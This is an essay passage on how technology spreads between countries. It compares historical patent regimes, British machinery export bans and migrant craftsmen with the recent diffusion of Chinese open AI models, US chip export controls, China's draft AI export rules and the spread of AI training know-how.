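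The other reason copying countries strengthen their patent laws is pressure from abroad. Switzerland extended patents to chemical processes in 1907 after Germany, whose dye makers had started as copyists, threatened tariffs on Swiss dyes. The United States used similar threats against Korea in the 1980s. Ha-Joon Chang, in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), accuses rich countries of barring poor ones from the methods they themselves used to grow rich. He is largely right about the history. Whether these restrictions harm today's poor countries depends on whether they would have made good use of the freedom to copy, which varies a lot between countries.

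Local interests also shaped the details of copyright law. When the United States gave foreign authors copyright in 1891, printers secured a condition that the type for those authors' books be set in America. Khan concluded from the American record that a country's choice of copyright law depends on its level of development. If so, the fact that rich countries have strong IP laws is poor evidence that the laws made them rich, since their wealth is partly why they adopted the laws.

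### Chinese models in American products

Chinese AI developers were followers only a few years ago. The first model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, released in 2023, used the architecture that Meta had published with Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models, finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. The Chinese lead has since grown.

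China leads the United States in downloads of open models on every count, but the gap ranges from about one percentage point to sixteen depending on the method. Most of the data come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, it gave Chinese models 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%, with more than half going to models from individuals and international groups. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports figures from the same project that put China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. Those figures include 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models, more than the 2.2 billion downloads in the paper's entire dataset, so they must rest on a looser count. The shares also depend on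 whether an adapted model is credited to the person who adapted it or to the company that made the original. Hugging Face (2026) itself put the Chinese share at 41% in the year to March 2026.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Adaptations are a better measure, since someone has to do some work to make one. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Google's and Meta's models combined. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own figure was over 300,000.

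American companies are among those adapting Chinese models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past seven months, American open-source models 'copied homework' from China", 2026), from Tencent's technology news service, summarises a Hugging Face report on January to July 2026. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) that American organisations released in those months were versions of Chinese ones. But many were only compressed copies or conversions for a particular chip, and companies such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab also trained their own large models.

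On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It has the most detailed evidence so far on how American companies use Chinese AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises its three case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent programmer recognised the Moonshot model.

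Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, which is unusual by historical standards. The German dye makers took foreign recipes and then sold dye to the foreigners. Chinese developers also supply Western firms now, but many of those firms pay only for the computers that run the models. China has caught up in the sense that American companies choose some of its models over American ones, at least when they want something cheap that they can modify. The best closed models are still American, and being chosen by American companies does not guarantee Chinese developers commercial success.

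The chairmen attribute much of China's progress to distillation from American models through fraudulent accounts. Whatever distillation contributed, open publication also mattered, and it sets AI apart from the earlier cases. Meta put Llama's weights online, whereas Perkin did not send the Germans his recipe. The weights were about as easy to obtain in Jakarta as in Hangzhou, so access to Llama cannot explain why China pulled ahead of other followers. In the count by Longpre and colleagues, France had 1.0% of recent downloads and Germany 0.4%. The main explanation must be what each country could do with the weights, which depends on engineers, chips and money. South Korea is trying to build the same capacity by backing five national developers. Hugging Face reports that by February 2026, three Korean models were trending on its site at once.

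The committee chairs fear that American firms are becoming dependent on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. But their own case studies provide mixed evidence. DoorDash estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a router on a rural tower is much harder. However, a model can be harder to identify than a router, since Cursor's customers did not know whose model they were using.

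Early signs suggest that Chinese developers may start protecting their technology, as earlier copiers did. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would apply only to future releases, so Airbnb could keep running the Qwen files it already has, much as a German dye maker could keep using a process it had mastered before 1877. But the old files would lose their value faster than a dye recipe did. Hugging Face reports that developers' interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a firm that relied on free Chinese releases would soon notice if they stopped.

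## Bans on exporting machines, chips and skills

A country with a technical lead can try to prevent copying by keeping its machines, and the people who understand them, at home. Britain tried this for almost 150 years. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of the frames used for knitting stockings. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice craftsmen to work abroad, after the financier John Law had recruited 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, for workshops in France. It banned the export of tools for wool and silk in 1750 and for cotton and linen in 1774. By the end of the 1780s the bans also covered equipment for making iron and steel.

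### Penalties and smuggling

The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, set out the penalties. A recruiter faced a year in prison and a fine of £500 for each craftsman, about ten years' pay for someone earning £1 a week. Both penalties doubled for a second offence. An exporter of tools forfeited them and paid £200. The ban also covered models and plans of some machines. Customs officers who knowingly let tools through could lose their jobs. Half of each fine went to whoever brought the case, which gave people a reason to inform.

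The Board of Trade, the government's committee on commerce, coordinated enforcement. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board's records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the officials' ingenuity.

An officer had to recognise a craftsman before he could stop him from leaving. This was hard to do among the about 100,000 people who left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, because a skilled spinner looked much like a farmhand. Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, and wrote home in 1817 that the customs officers there had asked how he got away without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem saying that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

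Machinery was bulkier, but smugglers could take it apart. They could also legally ship it between British ports, and so get it to a quiet harbour. An informer told the Board in 1822 that smugglers hid machines in packages, sent them to places such as Rye and had fishermen take them across the Channel.

In 1843 William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, explained why customs officers could not stop machines from being smuggled out of Britain. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records him saying that Britain had no general system of export duties, so nobody examined every outgoing parcel. Officers could seize smuggled brandy after it had come ashore, but a machine smuggled abroad was soon out of their reach. If they seized part of a machine, it was useless to anyone but the owner, who could buy it back at the sale for very little and ship it again.

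Other exporters lied about what they were shipping. According to Hansard's record of an 1841 debate, *Exportation of Machinery*, one man shipped 500 spiral cutters, used for trimming woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", which are farm tools. In the same debate, the Manchester MP Mark Philips read from a pamphlet in which machine makers said that smugglers' fees added 10% to 25% to the price of small machinery, 40% to 50% to that of bulky machinery, and 25% on average to that of a whole cotton mill.

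By then the ban had large exceptions. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824, and from 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery. Jeremy counted 2,098 applications up to 1843, and the Board refused only about a tenth of them. William Huskisson, who ran the Board in the 1820s, had meant to allow exports of heavy machines and hold back light, ingenious ones. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, complained that officials in practice went by the diameter of a screw. They also allowed exports of machine tools, which Tennent compared to giving foreigners the tree while refusing to send them the fruit, because tools such as lathes and planing machines were used to build other machines.

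### Slater and Lowell

Samuel Slater learned cotton spinning in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) reports that Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a man for building a textile machine. In 1789, aged 21, he left disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. American Heritage adds that customs agents searched passengers bound for America, so he took no papers except proof of his apprenticeship, which he hid.

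The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had already bought machines based on Arkwright's design. The New England Historical Society recounts that he could not get them to work, but Slater could. Their water-powered mill at Pawtucket started on December 20, 1790, according to the Library of Congress' *First American Cotton Mill*.

Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills about twenty years later to study the power loom. The National Park Service says he memorised how it worked, but according to a Macmillan textbook he secretly made detailed drawings. The difference matters legally because a customs officer could confiscate drawings but not what he remembered. Lowell was not a mechanic. Harvard Magazine reports that he raised $400,000 and hired the engineer Paul Moody, and the two built a working loom at Waltham, Massachusetts. Unlike Slater, who brought the skill to make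 a British design work, Lowell brought the design and found the skill in America.

### Makers of machines against users of machines

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, attacked the ban on exporting machinery in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He imagines two manufacturers of the same article, one in a rich country with excellent machinery and the other in a poor country with cheap labour. When the manufacturer in the rich country improves a machine, his competitor first learns of it from a fall in the price. The competitor economises, studies the product for clues and tries to improve his own machines. He eventually travels to the rich country, where factory owners are reluctant to admit him and workmen may mislead him. Even if he gets perfect drawings, he must build the machine with worse tools. Babbage supposed that all this took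 two or three years, by which time the inventor had recovered much of the cost and could afford to cut prices further.

Babbage concluded that Britain's lead came from constant improvement, which a foreigner could not buy. He quoted testimony to Parliament that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier and not kept up would be driven out of business by those who stayed. Machine makers would also offer a new design to their neighbours first, since they were easier to deal with. London makers charged foreigners 5% to 25% extra.

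This argument has a gap, because most of the steps that slow down Babbage's foreigner, such as the spying and the slow copying, disappear if he can order the machine from Manchester. Babbage's story therefore also shows what a working ban would have protected. His better points are that a factory needs good organisation as well as good machines, and that the ban harmed the makers of machines to protect the users. The makers were more skilled and better paid, and exports would have created more of their jobs.

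The two groups lined up much as he described. Master machine makers and their mechanics petitioned for repeal. Cotton spinners had opposed it in the 1820s because they feared that foreign orders would raise the price of machines, but most had stopped objecting by the 1840s. Flax spinners and Nottingham lace makers held out longer. The Spectator disputed the lace makers' case in 1841, pointing out that France had 2,000 lace machines and still bought large quantities of British net. Some opponents were instead defending restrictions on the corn trade. Hansard records that one MP warned in the 1843 debate that free trade in machinery would infallibly lead to free trade in corn.

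Gladstone argued for repeal partly on the grounds that the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs very little. A foreign manufacturer paid 20% to 30% more than a British one for a machine of equal quality. After repeal he could buy a British machine, but transport would add about 10% and import duty 10% to 15%, so he would save only 5% to 10%. Machinery accounted for perhaps 5% of the value of the goods it made, so the ban raised foreigners' costs by between a quarter and a half of one percent. Parliament repealed the ban that August.

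### What the bans delayed

Smuggling shows that people evaded the bans, but the bans may still have had an effect. We know about Slater because he got through, while a spinner who stayed in Derbyshire for fear of losing his property left no such record. By 1843 the bans also had few defenders with a reason to investigate what they had achieved earlier. Even Gladstone conceded that they had seemed to work for some time.

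The best evidence that migrant craftsmen once mattered is how hard it was to use machines abroad without them. In 1783 someone imported a spinning mule, then the most advanced spinning machine, into Philadelphia. Joseph Hague, who had built a simpler machine called a jenny there eight years before, could not put it together. When Parliament took evidence in 1824, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay said that the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias to copy machines. Manchester manufacturers replied that even a model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. Jeremy thinks each side was generalising from its own trade. Maudslay had pioneered precision tools that replaced much of the manual skill needed to build machines, but foreigners did not yet have them. As such tools spread, drawings became more useful and migrant craftsmen less necessary.

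The jenny reached Philadelphia within five years of its British patent, but Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, took 21 years to work properly in America. The emigration law did not apply to Hague, who sailed from Liverpool in 1774, when Pennsylvania was still a colony, whereas Slater had to break it. The ban probably accounts for part of the longer delay, but nobody can say how much. The water frame belonged to a system of powered machines, which was much harder to reproduce than a hand-worked jenny, and the War of Independence came in between.

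By the 1830s the ban worked more like a tax, and it was heavier on some machines than on others. Tennent reported that a new linen-yarn mill at Ghent had cost £8 a spindle, against £4 10s to £5 in Belfast, partly because the Ghent building had room for 50% more spindles. Even so, the gap was much larger than Gladstone's 20% to 30%, and the Board of Trade guarded linen machinery more closely than any other kind.

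The tax also protected foreign machine makers from British competition. *Unstable Diffusion* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bans pushed Americans to build and export their own machines. The evidence is stronger for continental Europe. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in the boom year of 1838. When Britain relaxed the rules for some machines, Belgian makers complained to their government that they were losing that business, and British makers heard that Zurich had given up making cotton machinery. The ban had presumably been helping these firms, but it did not create them on its own. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic whose workshop at Liège became one of the largest, had built up his business while war and Napoleon's blockade kept British goods out.

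After repeal, Lancashire firms such as Platt Brothers equipped mills around the world, as Babbage had hoped. In the twentieth century, some of those mills in India and Japan took much of Lancashire's cloth trade. The spinners had feared this, but it took more than two generations, and the ban probably would not have prevented it, since it had failed to stop smuggling by fishing boat.

### American controls on AI chips

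Like the British laws, American controls cover the product, the equipment for making it and the people who know how to make it. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for manufacturing them. The rules also bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. Within days the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

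The United States has been strictest about chipmaking machines, the counterpart of the machine tools about which Britain was most lenient. It has at times let Nvidia sell weaker or older chips to China, but China has never received ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and which no other company sells. TSMC makes most leading AI chips, and American rules extend to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Having so few suppliers makes these controls easier to enforce than Britain's were in 1840, when a foreigner turned away by one Manchester workshop could try another.

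Governments can also detect more than they could then. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog essay based on Jeremy's research, notes that British smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, whereas foreign companies today often obey American rules because they fear the penalties. Smuggling continues, and some of the methods are old ones. In a case announced in December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of an invented company.

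In 1800, a manufacturer in Paris could not operate a spinning machine located in Lancashire, but a Chinese developer today can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet without importing them. The United States responded by requiring a licence, from November 19, 2026, for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

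*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule may not end that access completely, though.

Doubling the time between releases would not necessarily double a developer's average lag behind the leaders. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind the leaders at release. Just before the next release it is nine months behind, so the average lag is six months. With a release every twelve months, the average rises to nine, provided each new model is still only three months behind at release. If the developer has less computing power, its new models might well be further behind.

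Gladstone's calculation also gives a larger figure for AI. If machinery makes up 5% of the cost of cloth, a 25% surcharge on machinery adds 1.25% to the total. If computing makes up half the cost of developing a model, the same surcharge adds 12.5%. A shortage of chips is worse than a surcharge, because a training run on half the usual number takes about twice as long while competitors keep improving, whereas a mill with half the usual number of spindles can still sell all the cloth it makes.

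### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

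The exemption for public technology avoids the mistake Britain made when it banned the export of machine plans while anyone in London could buy an encyclopaedia with drawings of the machines. Beijing's power is over the next release, because it could delay or refuse the licence.

China's draft does not restrict remote use of models, while the American rule restricts remote use of chips. The difference is justified because someone who rents chips can train a model and keep it, whereas someone who pays for a model's answers gets only the answers, although these may be useful for distillation.

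### What a ban can hold, and for how long

Chip-making equipment is the easiest of these things to withhold, because it is enormous, needs constant servicing and comes from very few suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had yet to produce a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, who like Slater had worked on the original machines. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China was already unable to buy such machines in 2019, so by either date the ban would have held for about a decade.

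A ban on chip exports can limit how many chips a country gets, but it cannot keep them all out. The number matters because a few thousand smuggled chips can run a finished model for many users, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands or more. The ban can last for years if officials keep closing gaps such as remote access. But it also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, much as Britain's ban on machine exports protected machine makers in Liège, and the ban would weaken if their chips improved.

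Skills and methods are much harder to contain. The American rule on people works because it applies to citizens with careers and employers to protect, and covers only certain kinds of work for certain plants. A general ban on researchers moving abroad would be as offensive to a free country as the law of 1719. It might also backfire as that law did. Babbage thought the fear of punishment had kept more emigrants from coming home than it had kept craftsmen from leaving.

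Export law adds least to the protection of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Such a rule can stop a law-abiding company from putting its model on a foreign server, but preventing theft depends on the developer's own security, because files cross borders without customs checks. Even perfect security preserves a developer's lead only until someone else trains an equally good model, and open-weight developers have lately been doing that within months. The 2025 rule exempted weights that were already public, as China's draft does, because licensing cannot undo thousands of downloads.

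## Knowledge carried by people and by manuals

Britain could not keep the codified knowledge in encyclopaedia drawings at home because anyone could buy a copy. It could not keep Slater's skill at home either, because he carried it in his head. His knowledge was largely tacit. A master spinner, for example, cannot write down every movement of her hands, partly because she is unaware of some of them, so an apprentice has to stand beside her, watch and try.

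Even modern scientists depend on this kind of contact. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None got one working from written sources alone.

Most techniques require knowledge from both people and manuals, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The most useful evidence comes from cases where skilled people moved but little else did, or where machines and books arrived without teachers.

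### Weavers and chemists who fled

In October 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, and about 200,000 French Protestants, known as Huguenots, fled. Three weeks later Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, offered them refuge, loans to start businesses and 15 years free of most taxes. Between 16,000 and 20,000 moved to his country, which had about 1.5 million people. They brought the knitting loom for stockings, new ways to dye cloth and cotton printing. In return for start-up money, the government often required them to train local apprentices.

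Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, looked for effects of Huguenot immigration on Prussian textile production a century later. He combined lists of Huguenot settlers in 1700 with an 1802 Prussian survey of 750 textile manufactories. For each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700, manufactories there produced about 1.5% more in 1802 from the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials. Huguenots made up 5.8% of the population in the average town that took them in, which implies about 9% higher productivity.

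To address the possibility that Huguenots chose towns with a promising textile trade, Hornung used towns' plague losses during the Thirty Years' War to predict where Huguenots would settle. Officials had steered many of them to towns with such losses. He then compared productivity with the predicted share of Huguenots instead of the actual share. The estimated increase in productivity roughly doubled, to about 3.4% for each percentage point in the Huguenot share, but the estimate covers only 57 towns and is imprecise. It is also valid only if the wartime losses did not affect textile productivity in some other way. Hornung found no sign that larger or better-connected towns had lost more people, though the records are too thin to be conclusive.

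Nobody recorded who taught whom, so the evidence for teaching is indirect. Hornung found that manufactories farther from a Huguenot colony were less productive in 1802, but found no clear effect outside textiles. Most of the first Huguenot manufactories had failed long before, because Prussia had few buyers for luxury cloth, but their apprentices and equipment outlasted them. Counting the surviving firms after 20 years would have made the policy look like a failure.

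The Nazis' dismissal of Jewish scientists provides a later test, in a field that already had plenty of books. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) divides chemistry into 166 fields using the patent office's categories. The émigrés had American patents in 60 of these fields, and other German chemists, but no émigrés, had them in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

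The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to boom anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate from the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, wherever those chemists later went, and found an increase of 71%. They think the first figure is too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. DuPont, for instance, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

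The larger estimate is hard to take literally. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* puts it at 170 extra patents per field per year. Across 60 fields, that is more than 10,000 a year, which is a lot to credit to 26 professors, even though a patent listed in several fields counts several times. Many younger chemists also fled and worked in the same fields, so the estimate partly reflects their work too. Some of the fields may also have been growing faster already, since the estimate falls most when Moser and colleagues allow for earlier trends. The evidence that émigrés increased American invention is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

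Patenting in the émigrés' fields increased because newcomers entered, not because inventors already working there became more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Moser (2015), in *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, attributes this to émigrés training younger scientists and drawing others into their subjects. Americans could already read German chemistry journals, so the émigrés probably supplied something the journals lacked, such as supervision and a sense of which problems were worth trying.

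### Soviet machines with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", a group of industrial complexes that cost the equivalent of 45% of China's GDP in 1949. Each plant was supposed to receive Soviet machinery, blueprints, and experts who would stay about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and taught supervisors how to plan production and control quality. They also had each outgoing shift inspect the machines before handing them over, so that the next shift could start at once.

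Deliveries ran late, and in 1960 the two governments fell out and the aid stopped. By then some steel plants had both machines and training, some had only machines, and some had neither. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for four decades. The plants had started out similar and followed similar trends before the Soviet transfers, which makes it more plausible that the delays were due to luck.

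For about six years, plants that received only machines did better than plants that received neither machines nor training. Then the advantage shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that received both machines and training produced about 20% more than the machines-only plants within 20 years, and about 50% more after 40.

The gap widened because the trained engineers could replace the Soviet equipment as it became obsolete. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, only the plants that had received training developed new steelmaking processes and adopted modern machinery. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, while firms linked to the plants that had received only machines did not.

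The machines-only plants also had blueprints, so they had some codified knowledge. But much of the training was classroom teaching of material already in textbooks. The study is therefore good evidence for the value of teachers, but less direct evidence for the value of knowledge that nobody can write down.

### Japan translates the Industrial Revolution

Most of the world in 1870 had little to read about modern industry. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. Of these books, 84% were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

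When the lord of Satsuma, in southern Japan, wanted to read an English book about cotton spinning, he had to send it to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which his adviser knew. That took a year. The adviser opened Japan's first modern spinning mill in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

Translators into Japanese at first had no words for a steam engine or a telegraph. They needed to invent words and agree on them, because readers would be lost if each translator used different ones. The Japanese government took on this problem after American warships arrived in 1853. Its Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new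 Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

The Japanese government also paid for translations. Among the translators of technical books from 1870 to 1885 whom Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74% were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work because a rival could paraphrase a translation and sell it, an example of Arrow's problem. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890, by which time only English and French had more technical books.

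Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and about 60% from 1896. To test whether translated technical books had helped, Juhász and colleagues checked whether the industries with the most to learn from British technology grew fastest. They measured how much each industry had to learn by comparing the words in its technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The manuals were 460 English-language books, so the measure does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate.

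The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts. It multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose the patents use "spindle" three times, "steam" four times and "hearth" never. A yarn manual uses them four, three and zero times, and a charcoal manual zero, three and four times. Each list has a length of five, so the yarn manual scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25, or 0.96, and the charcoal manual scores (4×3) / 25, or 0.48. The real lists contain thousands of words and phrases, and give less weight to common ones, so the scores are much lower. Textile yarn scored highest, at about 0.15, while fuel wood and charcoal scored below 0.01.

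Over the 25 years from the early 1880s to the late 1900s, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. The difference in exports is very large when compounded over that period, probably because some industries exported almost nothing at the start. The score accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in export growth between industries.

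The timing fits the translations. Juhász and colleagues separately compared industries' growth from 1875 to several different end years. Up to 1880, industries with higher scores grew more slowly. The relationship was close to zero by 1890 and clearly positive by 1895. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and its new government had made most of its famous reforms by 1875, so neither explains why the change came so late.

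Other countries provide a second comparison. In regions that did not speak one of the four main technical languages, exports grew about 7 points a year more slowly for each standard deviation. In regions that did, the figure was about 8 points higher, or just above zero. So regions where people could read the books avoided falling behind in the newer industries, but none matched Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest this is because Japan had more left to learn.

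The result holds up in many checks, including ones that use American patents or leave out textiles. But the score measures how much an industry could gain from British technology by any route. A Lancashire engineer or an imported loom would also have helped a spinning mill more than a charcoal burner. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked over 9,500 person-years in total. One purchasing agent had advised hiring an instructor, whom the agent called a "live machine", with each machine bought.

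Schooling is even harder to rule out as an explanation, because it grew at the same time as the books. About 40% of boys attended school in 1874, and 91% in 1890. Many of them would have started work just as exports took off. The translations may have worked only because these boys could read them, in which case the books and the schools share the credit.

China's experience suggests that books are not enough. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but incomes grew little until after Mao's death in 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, and conclude that codification is necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. They have better evidence that it is not sufficient than that it is necessary. To show that it is necessary, they would have to rule out every other route, and Slater brought spinning machines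 to Rhode Island without a manual.

### What a weights file conveys

Downloading a model's weights is like receiving a finished mill rather than a manual on spinning. People can use the weights with little understanding of how the model was made, and the weights convey more to such users than any manual or blueprint has.

The file also reveals the model's design, since running a model requires knowing how its parts fit together. According to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. It said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and named two features of the design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Competitors can study and reuse features like these.

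But the weights do not record how the developer chose and cleaned the training text, which experiments failed, or how engineers rescued a training run that was going wrong. All of this affected the weights, but nobody can reliably work it out from them. Like a Chinese steel plant that had Soviet machines and blueprints but no teachers, a company that has only the weights can produce a lot today but will struggle to build a replacement.

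The comparison with steel is too pessimistic in two respects. A company that uses an open model can download a newer one for as long as someone keeps releasing them, whereas a steel plant had to build a new blast furnace. The company can also learn by training the model further, as Anysphere did when it built its coding model on one of Moonshot's. This gives engineers practice with the later stages of training but not the first, in which a developer uses trillions of words and months of computing to produce a model with general abilities. Open weights therefore help a great deal with diffusion but only moderately with catching up to the leading developers.

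### How training methods get out

AI developers used to explain their methods in papers, but the leading American ones now explain much less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategically important. The Information (2026) describes a campaign by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, to persuade academics to publish more openly because companies are disclosing less.

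The average company scored 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, well below the previous year's average (Stanford University, 2025). The index covers matters such as environmental impact as well as training data, so a low score does not always mean that a company is hiding something a rival could use. Toner argues that governments mostly need to know what a model can do, what goals its developer trained it to pursue and why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and that companies can disclose this without giving away their training methods.

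Chinese companies have moved less far toward secrecy. A 2026 preprint, described in a news story carried by the blog Roughly Daily, found that AI firms in China consistently published more papers than those in the United States. The number of papers is a poor measure of their usefulness, but two examples show how much knowledge a detailed paper can spread.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, but it kept the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also published a paper on how it had trained the model, including two approaches that had not worked. Within days, a group led by a doctoral student at Berkeley had reproduced the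 basic effect in a very small model for about $30. Hugging Face began a project to reconstruct the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released.

Secrecy therefore gave OpenAI a lead of about four months on this method, and competitors could learn where to look even from its charts. The $30 experiment, however, fell far short of producing a competitive model. It showed that the principle worked on a simple number game, much as a spinning jenny in a Philadelphia workshop had shown that machines could spin yarn.

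The second example is Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training. The researcher Keller Jordan described it in a blog post in December 2024. By February 2025 Moonshot had published the changes needed to use it on larger models, and in July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. During training, its engineers found that some of the model's internal values grew dangerously large at that scale, and they had to invent a remedy. The blog post could not have covered this problem, because nobody had yet tried Muon on a model that size. Moonshot then published the remedy too, so anyone could read what its engineers had learned from experience.

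Jordan, meanwhile, had joined OpenAI. Companies pay heavily to hire people like him. In mid-2025 Meta recruited more than ten OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that papers and open weights don't contain everything a developer needs. But they don't measure the value of know-how alone, because companies also hire researchers for their future ideas and to deprive rivals of them. The group that Meta built around its recruits did not release its first model, Muse Spark, until April 2026.

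The law affects how quickly people can carry know-how to a competitor. California courts do not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. British law allows more of these agreements, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year. The company presumably thought much of what they knew would be out of date by then.

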